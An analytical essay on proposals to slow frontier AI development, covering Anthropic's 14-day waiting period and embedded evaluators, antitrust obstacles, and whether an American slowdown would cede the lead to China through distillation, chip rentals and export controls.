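Evaluators are supposed to reduce that fear. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. They would have ongoing access much like an employee's, and would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents. NDTV Profit adds that they could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that METR was already studying the speed of Anthropic's research when Amodei made the promise, and that in October Anthropic agreed to let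 METR assess the company's models and safety practices.

The arrangement has so far fallen short of the promise. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators fully employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. This is a serious limitation because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts only if rivals would discover a breach quickly, and an evaluator who can't see everything may miss one.

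### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Amodei calls some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. NDTV Profit reports that he wants governments to help arrange the companies' discussions and grant limited exemptions from antitrust law.

He has reason to be cautious. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts generally treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its effects. Good intentions offer little protection. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Act does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful.

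Agreements to hold back a technology can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case the same year. AI companies could argue that their delay, unlike the carmakers', would protect the public, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements, expressly including those that limit technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits consumers share, provided that the restrictions are indispensable and do not eliminate competition.

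Under competition law, sharing incident reports or writing a common safety test would probably be much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates or a maximum speed of research. A statute that required every company to wait would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the law rather than a private deal. Competition law may help explain why the companies have not signed a joint pause, but it doesn't stop any of them from adopting a longer waiting period alone, because Section 1 doesn't apply to a company that slows down entirely on its own.

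### What Anthropic held back in November

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) proposed a law for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing without such a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and slower frontier development overall.

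His suggested speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, which a qualified government agency could extend substantially. He would set the limit there because AI companies have for years used their models for mundane jobs such as filtering data, and banning all such uses would make little sense. But he considers full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company.

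Anthropic has adopted its 14-day version as an experiment and applies it to each new model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the period over time. Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts, but Tech Trenches objects that he doesn't say anyone will check that the company observes the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the model.

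Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security teams, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. It also reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

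Anthropic had already mentioned this delay in the risk factors of its October 26 prospectus, as Tech Trenches, which is run by a developer, pointed out. The company said there that it had put off pretraining "for more than a month" to guard against theft of the model. Outsiders can't check the delay directly because they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches nevertheless argues that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

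Anthropic also held back finished models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models, and The Straits Times adds that it delayed the full internal deployment of one. Delaying internal deployment could slow AI-driven research more than delaying public release. Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

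### Why Amodei won't stop altogether

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also thinks a careful company does more good by staying in the race than by leaving it, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. OpenAI's promise to match the commitment on evaluators is some evidence that good practices can spread this way. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field.

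thezvi thinks that this trade is a poor one, because Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy safety practices that he considers "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely without explaining why he believes it, or how he would find out that he was wrong.

Amodei's reasons lead to different conclusions about a pause that included everyone. If authoritarian states stopped too, the worry about them would disappear, but the pause would still mean losing AI's benefits, and someone confident of building AI safely would see little reason to give those up. thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause covering all the relevant parties. If he would, he and his critics disagree mainly about what is achievable; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

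### What does a 14-day wait cost the leader?

Anthropic directly loses less than 14 days of progress per model, because its research continues with the older model. If a new model would make research 10% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 12.7 days with the new one, so the company would lose about 1.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the loss would be seven days. The company can still sell the new model in the meantime.

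Small delays add up over several generations, because each model arrives later and so starts work on its successor later. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the total delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The table's first milestone is AI that does research as well as the best humans, which would fully automate AI R&D. The second is AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

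| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges of possible outcomes. For the longer period, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

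How much a four-week delay matters depends on how close the competition is. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On Lifland's figures, a company with a three-month lead that adopted the 14-day rule alone would lose about a sixth of its lead by the first milestone and nearly a third by the second. A one-month lead would be almost gone by the second. A 60-to-90-day wait would use up more than a three-month lead by then. This helps explain why Amodei adopted a two-week wait for his own company and wants Congress to impose two or three months on everyone.

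Amodei calls the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial", and it would be about half of a three-month lead. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right. The next large model will reach customers weeks later, which could be expensive for Anthropic, but the company's other research will continue to bring advances in the meantime. A measure can therefore cost a company a lot of money and still do little to slow AI-driven research.

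### Reasons to keep going

Anthropic kept releasing models while it argued for a slower pace. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, ten days before the stock-market listing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the listing raised $81 billion, the most on record. The company also has public shareholders to satisfy, and it warned them in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

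Investors didn't seem to mind the delay this time, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. But Tech Trenches points out that an index provider added the company to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. The Straits Times reports that the price had fallen below the initial $83 the week before. A company with a falling share price and a rival pulling ahead might find a six-week delay much harder to justify.

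Google was one such rival. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan website, reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, appeared on November 18, and Google claimed first place for it on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". A competitor of Anthropic could see from this release schedule how much could change during a six-week delay. The schedule doesn't prove that Google was careless about safety, since the company may have taken precautions that outsiders can't see.

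A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how far superintelligence may surpass human abilities, and raising the limit as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They think even an AI that tries to do what people intend could be hard to control if it were far beyond their understanding. This reason for restraint also applies to an instruction-following AGI.

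According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal builds on an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on November 22. OpenAI suggests comparing models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, but the other tests would matter because two models that predict text equally well can differ a good deal in what later training has taught them to do.

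OpenAI also said that its September pause had weakened its competitive position, and cited this as a reason for standards that apply to everyone. A company that loses ground by holding back may hesitate to do it again if its rivals won't follow, though OpenAI did pause before any such standards existed. It also asked other developers to join it in promising never to give up human control in order to build superintelligence, but Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's proposal includes no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body.

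### Who should set the pace?

Some critics think established companies would benefit from the rules they are asking for. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply, so those companies would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He also objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker reports both objections.

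Amodei answers that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. This protects most start-ups, but Tech Trenches replies that a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same testing, evaluators and waiting period as Anthropic, with a fraction of the money. The objection is stronger for audits and evaluators, which cost roughly the same whatever a company's income and so burden small challengers most, than for a waiting period. The kind Anthropic has adopted applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it delays the leader and gives followers time to catch up.

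In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he wants regulation. But he doesn't think the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. Amodei partly agrees about self-regulation: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

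Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some reason for suspicion. According to Tech Trenches, journalists in October obtained a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic employee soon said the company would revise the part about state laws, and Amodei argued in his November essay that states should remain free to go further than Congress. The company may have changed its mind, or it may want less from Congress than its chief executive asks for in public.

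Other critics think the measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would gain humanity 84 days if research stopped during each wait. But research would continue with older models, so the gain would be smaller, as suggested by Lifland's estimate of about four weeks for a comparable milestone. Häggström objects above all that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days but won't do so until his competitors must do the same. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

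Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that writers on AI risk were debating in late November. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it, while thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised Alexander's arguments. In Gan's model, a lab that nearly stops unilaterally lowers the risk but gives up most of its chance of leading the market. Häggström would accept that loss because he thinks the likely alternative is extinction. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a company that leaves the frontier gives up its influence over how everyone else builds AI.

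Lifland is closer to Häggström on the danger but pays more attention to what happens after the pause. He supports waiting periods and values the 14-day rule partly as practice for longer ones. But he thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China.

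## Would an American slowdown hand the lead to China?

How much American companies could slow down without losing their lead to China depends on how big that lead is, and on whether Chinese companies could keep up their present pace if American companies did slow down. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, quotes Donald Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

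Amodei is slightly more open to a slowdown. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Amodei's September essay, where he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow down by more, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

This worry is serious for anyone who expects AI-driven research to keep accelerating. A Chinese company that caught up could automate its research first and take the lead, and an authoritarian government might then hold whatever power the technology brings. Chinese models alarmed Americans repeatedly in 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at doing tasks on its own. That month Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company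 would equal Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027. Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

However, a month of American delay would shorten the American lead by less than the full month that "every month counts" suggests. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, so their progress depends partly on American progress.

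### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares models by their scores on its capabilities index and their release dates. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed frontier models on cyber tasks only. NDTV reports its finding that the leading Chinese models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Chris McGuire cited the assessment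 at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion and noted that Moonshot itself claimed to match the best American models.

As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, these figures all measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. A government considering a slowdown needs a forecast of how long the follower would take to reach today's frontier. If Chinese companies could manage only half the American pace on their own, they would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap, even if American companies stopped completely. Measured gaps also fluctuate because each company releases a model only every few weeks or months.

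Release dates don't account for unreleased models. For this reason, a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months to the American lead, a figure that is the writer's personal estimate. The analysis says Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the lead from computing power instead. According to ChinaTalk's account of the estimate, the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Past trends suggest that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months by copying American models, which leaves a gap close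 to the one Epoch measures.

A factor of 16 is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore like having four times as many chips.

The estimate of how much copying helps is the weaker half of this calculation, because it relies partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one of them, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A model near the frontier has less to learn from a better one than a small model does. The same article cites Saif Khan's view that the gap could almost double without copying. Khan has also written for the Institute for Progress, so his view may not be independent support.

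Chinese companies might instead be getting more out of each chip. If so, an American slowdown would not slow them much. ChinaTalk doubts this explanation because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also found no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2 that China uses computing power more efficiently.

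### How a follower gains from a leader

ChinaTalk uses the word "drafting" for everything a Chinese company gains by trailing an American one. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with less effort.

The most discussed form of drafting is distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in US Senate testimony as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. She described an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges. Anthropic later said that Alibaba alone had exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

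Distillation is valuable because it lets a follower train on the good solutions a leading model has found, without repeating the failed attempts. According to the Hindustan Times article, American companies now devote more than half of their computing power to reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model has to try many solutions before it finds a good one. In early 2024 the share was a twentieth.

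Even without distillation, Chinese companies would gain from trailing. The newest datasets and training tasks often sell much more cheaply a few months later, and a method that has worked for one company is less risky for the next. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. ChinaTalk also lists stolen secrets and talk at San Francisco house parties, and therefore suspects that drafting is worth a little more than 6.5 months.

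### If American companies slowed their research

ChinaTalk first considers a limit on what goes into American research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. It concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it.

One reason is that capability rises slowly with computing power. If each doubling of computing power is equivalent to 3.25 months of progress, American companies that gave up half their chips would eventually be about 3.25 months behind where they would otherwise have been. Giving up three quarters would put them 6.5 months behind.

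The other reason is that Chinese companies would have less to copy. How much this helps depends on whether they keep the gains they have already made from copying. They might keep the whole 6.5-month gain permanently and build on it. Or copying might always close about half the gap between the best American model and what Chinese companies could build alone, so they would gain less from it as that gap shrinks. The table illustrates both possibilities using the Institute for Progress figures, assuming that Chinese companies' own efforts continue at the same pace. The months are months of progress at today's speed.

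| American delay | American lead if China keeps its copying gains | American lead if copying recovers half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 months | China leads by 2.5 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 5.5 months | 0.5 months |

If Chinese companies keep their gains, Sacks is right that each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month. If copying makes up half the distance, each month of delay shortens the lead by only half a month, and American companies could fall 13 months behind schedule before losing it. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, because a Chinese company keeps the models, data and methods it has copied, but also learns things from each new American model that it would have been slow to discover alone.

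A limit on AI-driven research would create this delay gradually, since the work would continue more slowly. Suppose every American company slowed by a quarter to a half, the earlier rough estimate for Anthropic, and Chinese companies didn't slow at all. A seven-month lead would then last 14 to 28 months, or about twice as long if copying recovers half the distance. Even on the less favourable assumption, a year of restraint would not hand China the lead, though it might use up most of it.

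### If they held finished models back

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. If learning from American releases is worth about six months to Chinese companies, and every release comes six months later, they lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the gap between the best public American and Chinese models to change little, and the true gap, which includes unreleased models, to stay the same or grow.

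If copying recovers half the distance, the newest American model available to copy would be only seven months ahead of what Chinese companies could build alone, instead of 13. Copying it would move them forward by 3.5 months. They would then be 9.5 months behind the best hidden American model, though only 3.5 months behind the best public one, which might look alarming. The change would also take time, because Chinese companies could keep learning from models already released.

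American companies would lose some revenue in the meantime, but ChinaTalk notes that not all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Many customers would presumably keep using the older American model.

Delayed release protects the lead better than slower research does, but it restrains AI development much less. ChinaTalk says delayed release isn't pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before. Longer secrecy would also make it harder for American companies to trust one another's promises to slow down, and an unreleased model stays out of China's reach only if nobody steals it.

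ChinaTalk suggests combining delayed releases with slower research. If delaying releases widened the true gap by three months, American companies could slow their research by three months and keep their original lead over China.

### What if the copying stops?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who collect outputs to train their own models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data these customers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI says testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

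ChinaTalk gives several reasons for doubt. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Even if a model's reasoning is hidden, customers who use it to write software have to see the code and the model's actions. Chinese companies can check the code by running it and then train on what works. This matters particularly for AI-driven research, most of which is software work.

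The safeguards seem to be slowing some companies down. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, attributes the delay partly to the safeguards. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

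If copying ended altogether, the American lead would grow towards 13 months. Chinese progress would no longer depend on American progress, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by a month. But after a six-month delay, American companies would still be seven months ahead, compared with 3.5 months if copying still closed half the gap. Stopping the copying therefore makes a slowdown less of a threat to the American lead, even though it removes one reason to think China would slow down too.

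An American slowdown might also lead Chinese companies to do without American models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese media, he argued that a company copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would almost never overtake it. A company that followed his advice might fall behind for a year or two and then be much less affected by what American companies did.

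### Chips that China rents or smuggles

Export controls reduce the risk that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China, because they slow Chinese companies without speeding up American ones. By the Institute for Progress's figures, before accounting for copying, halving Chinese companies' computing power would widen the American lead by 3.25 months, the same amount as doubling American companies' computing power would.

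American export controls have had large loopholes. They stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in other countries. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it. The White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

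On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on rented computing power. A foreign data centre now needs a licence to receive chips if it gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models.

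The six months in that title refer to a lead in computing power, and the effect on models may be smaller. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing a third of its usable computing power would set China back by slightly less than two months. The Institute for Progress, whose figures Mint cites, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's supply comes from rented chips and another fifth from smuggled ones. Losing both would set China back by about 2.7 months. But these calculations count all chips equally, and China's domestic chips seldom come in clusters large enough to train a frontier model.

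Some companies would suffer far more than the average. A source told Reuters that Moonshot's major releases could come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. According to Mint, the technology giants can rely on stockpiled Nvidia chips and income from other businesses, whereas small developers must keep releasing models to raise money. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the measures to take effect at different times. Safeguards against copying would first affect the frequent updates to existing models, while the loss of rented chips would mainly affect the huge training runs behind new flagships.

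Nobody yet knows how strictly the government will enforce the rule. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain licences. ChinaTalk raises concerns about political pressure, because Trump pressed Nvidia's board into bringing back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips. A consultant quoted in Mint thinks middlemen could lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan.

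The controls may also become less effective over time. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that they could accelerate the adoption of Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If it can, the American advantage in computing power will shrink, and the United States will be able to slow down less without losing its lead. That would be an argument for slowing down while the advantage lasts.

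Some people who say America must not slow down have also wanted to sell China more chips. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was at the White House. Huang argues that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. This position is coherent but hard to reconcile with the belief that every month counts, since the chips would help Chinese companies catch up immediately and any dependence would benefit America only later.

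### Chinese companies automating their own research

The calculations so far assume that Chinese companies advance steadily through their own efforts. Copying American models could speed them up. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that Chinese developers secure gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is becoming able to speed up research. It notes that the Chinese company MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

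If that is right, even the pessimistic column of the table could be too optimistic. A company that copies a model good at programming can sell the copy and also use it for research, making discoveries that no American model contains. According to ChinaTalk, programming is where China has relied most on American models and where it is closest to the United States. In Anthropic's February report, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, and it concentrated on getting models to program by themselves.

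China's shortage of chips limits this danger, because automated researchers need computing power both to think and to run experiments. With one sixteenth of the Americans' chips, Chinese companies could run far fewer automated researchers. If experiments have to grow along with training runs, which is still unclear, the shortage would hold back China's automated research for as long as it lasted. But if better software can largely replace chips, a Chinese company that kept automating its research while American companies held off could overtake them in much less than 14 months.

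A limit on computing power and a limit on AI-driven research therefore carry different risks. American companies that gave up some of their chips would still have several times as many as their rivals and could automate as much research as they liked. If they gave up automated research and China didn't, they would be abandoning the activity whose gains might compound. This objection applies most strongly to a long, complete ban. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would shorten a seven-month lead only slightly, and American companies could drop a temporary limit if they noticed in time that Chinese research was accelerating.

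### How large a lead would be enough?

Anthropic treats falling behind as a real danger. Its May 2026 policy paper said that stricter export controls and action against distillation might let the United States and its allies lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an article in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of holding such views on faith and ignoring evidence against them. Many of the paper's critics share its factual claim that a shortage of computing power holds China back, but they disagree about what America should do with the lead.

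Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody could give her a number, though several had told her that stricter controls would make slowing down easier. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and that a demand to get ahead first can therefore defeat any proposal to regulate the pace of AI.

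Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Benchmarks have consistently shown China behind, yet people keep finding other reasons to think it is winning. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. She answers that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that electricity can't replace missing chips. Another is that Chinese researchers are going home. In response, she cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. She says some of China's advantages are real but would not change who leads at the frontier during a slowdown.

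The reaction to Kimi K3 supports her account of the mood. On ChinaTalk's podcast *Kimi and Xi* that week, Aqib Zakaria said America had been pulling further ahead in previous months, but now "everyone in the US AI community is a little bit afraid". By late November, after new American releases, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was reporting that the gap might widen to nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one widely used index, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model, although a change to the index explained part of the difference.

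Wanting a larger lead than the benchmarks seem to require can still be reasonable. The measured gap has varied between four and 14 months, so a government that slowed down by the average could lose its lead if the gap was smaller at the time. How quickly each country applies its models also matters. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as accepting less advanced models and compensating by putting them into robots, drones and factories faster. If that worked, America would need a lead in models just to stay level overall. Qian's complaint is fair against people who cite these uncertainties but never say what evidence would satisfy them. A government could answer it by announcing in advance what lead would trigger a slowdown and what Chinese advance would end one.

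### Speeding up in order to slow down

Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they have room for pacing. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, similarly want to extend the American lead to have more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they want governments to be ready for it.

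The United States can extend its lead by slowing China down with export controls and safeguards against copying. Qian notes that advancing American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, would also widen the gap, but that means doing more of the research that a slowdown is supposed to restrain.

Suppose American companies use AI-driven research to make an extra six months of progress. If nobody can copy them, their lead grows by six months. They can then pause for six months, but that only puts them where they would have been without the extra progress. If Chinese companies copy half of that progress, the American lead grows by only three months. American companies have then moved six months closer to dangerous capabilities but can pause for only three months, and Chinese companies have moved three months closer too.

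A sprint followed by a pause could still be worthwhile if the pause came at a better time. Safety researchers may learn more from next year's models than from today's, just as Amodei thinks they learn more from today's than they did from those of 2023. More capable AI could also do more of the safety work itself. But a company could lose control of its AI before the pause began, so anyone who expects the sprint to be the dangerous part should prefer to slow down earlier, with a smaller lead.

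Slowing China down has no such drawback, since it gives more time without bringing dangerous models any closer. But it is hard to do in practice, because chips still reach China through middlemen and copying resumes in new forms. It may also make Chinese leaders less willing to slow down themselves, because they would have little reason to believe that a rival deliberately keeping them behind wants a slowdown for safety's sake.

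## Could the United States and China agree on limits and check that they are kept?

If China slowed down too, American companies would have much less reason to fear falling behind. Both governments would have to want a limit, write it down and be able to tell whether the other was keeping to it. By the start of December 2026, they had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they had not published a joint text limiting AI-driven AI research.

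### What Washington wants

*Winning the Race*, the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, treats AI as a contest that the United States has to win. It calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and exports of American AI to allies. It also calls for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and supports research on how to understand and control AI. The plan sets no limit on how capable AI may become or how fast research may go. It does recommend technology that checks where advanced chips are, which is meant to stop smuggling but could also help verify an agreement with China.

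Trump has been blunter than the plan. On September 24, 2026, hours before he met Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that he claimed China's position was the same. Two days later he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at one to two years, compared with the average of seven months that Epoch AI measures.

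Amodei sees a lead as a chance to slow down, but Trump sees it as a reason to keep going and to keep China out. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He may have meant sharing technology, but the same attitude would rule out most inspections, because no government can check a rival's research without seeing some of it.

At home, Trump prefers voluntary promises. On September 29 he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. An auditor might create records that could be used in a later treaty, but the reported terms do not restrict the pace of research.

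The administration is divided on how much to regulate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led discussions of AI with Chinese officials, favours modest voluntary guardrails, but he doesn't want to slow down either. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told CNBC in November, "We must stay ahead." He argued that Chinese models are dangerous and that American companies at the frontier are the best defence against them.

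In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes much further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The pause would affect AI-driven research sooner than the ban, because a company can automate much of its research before anyone agrees that its AI has surpassed people.

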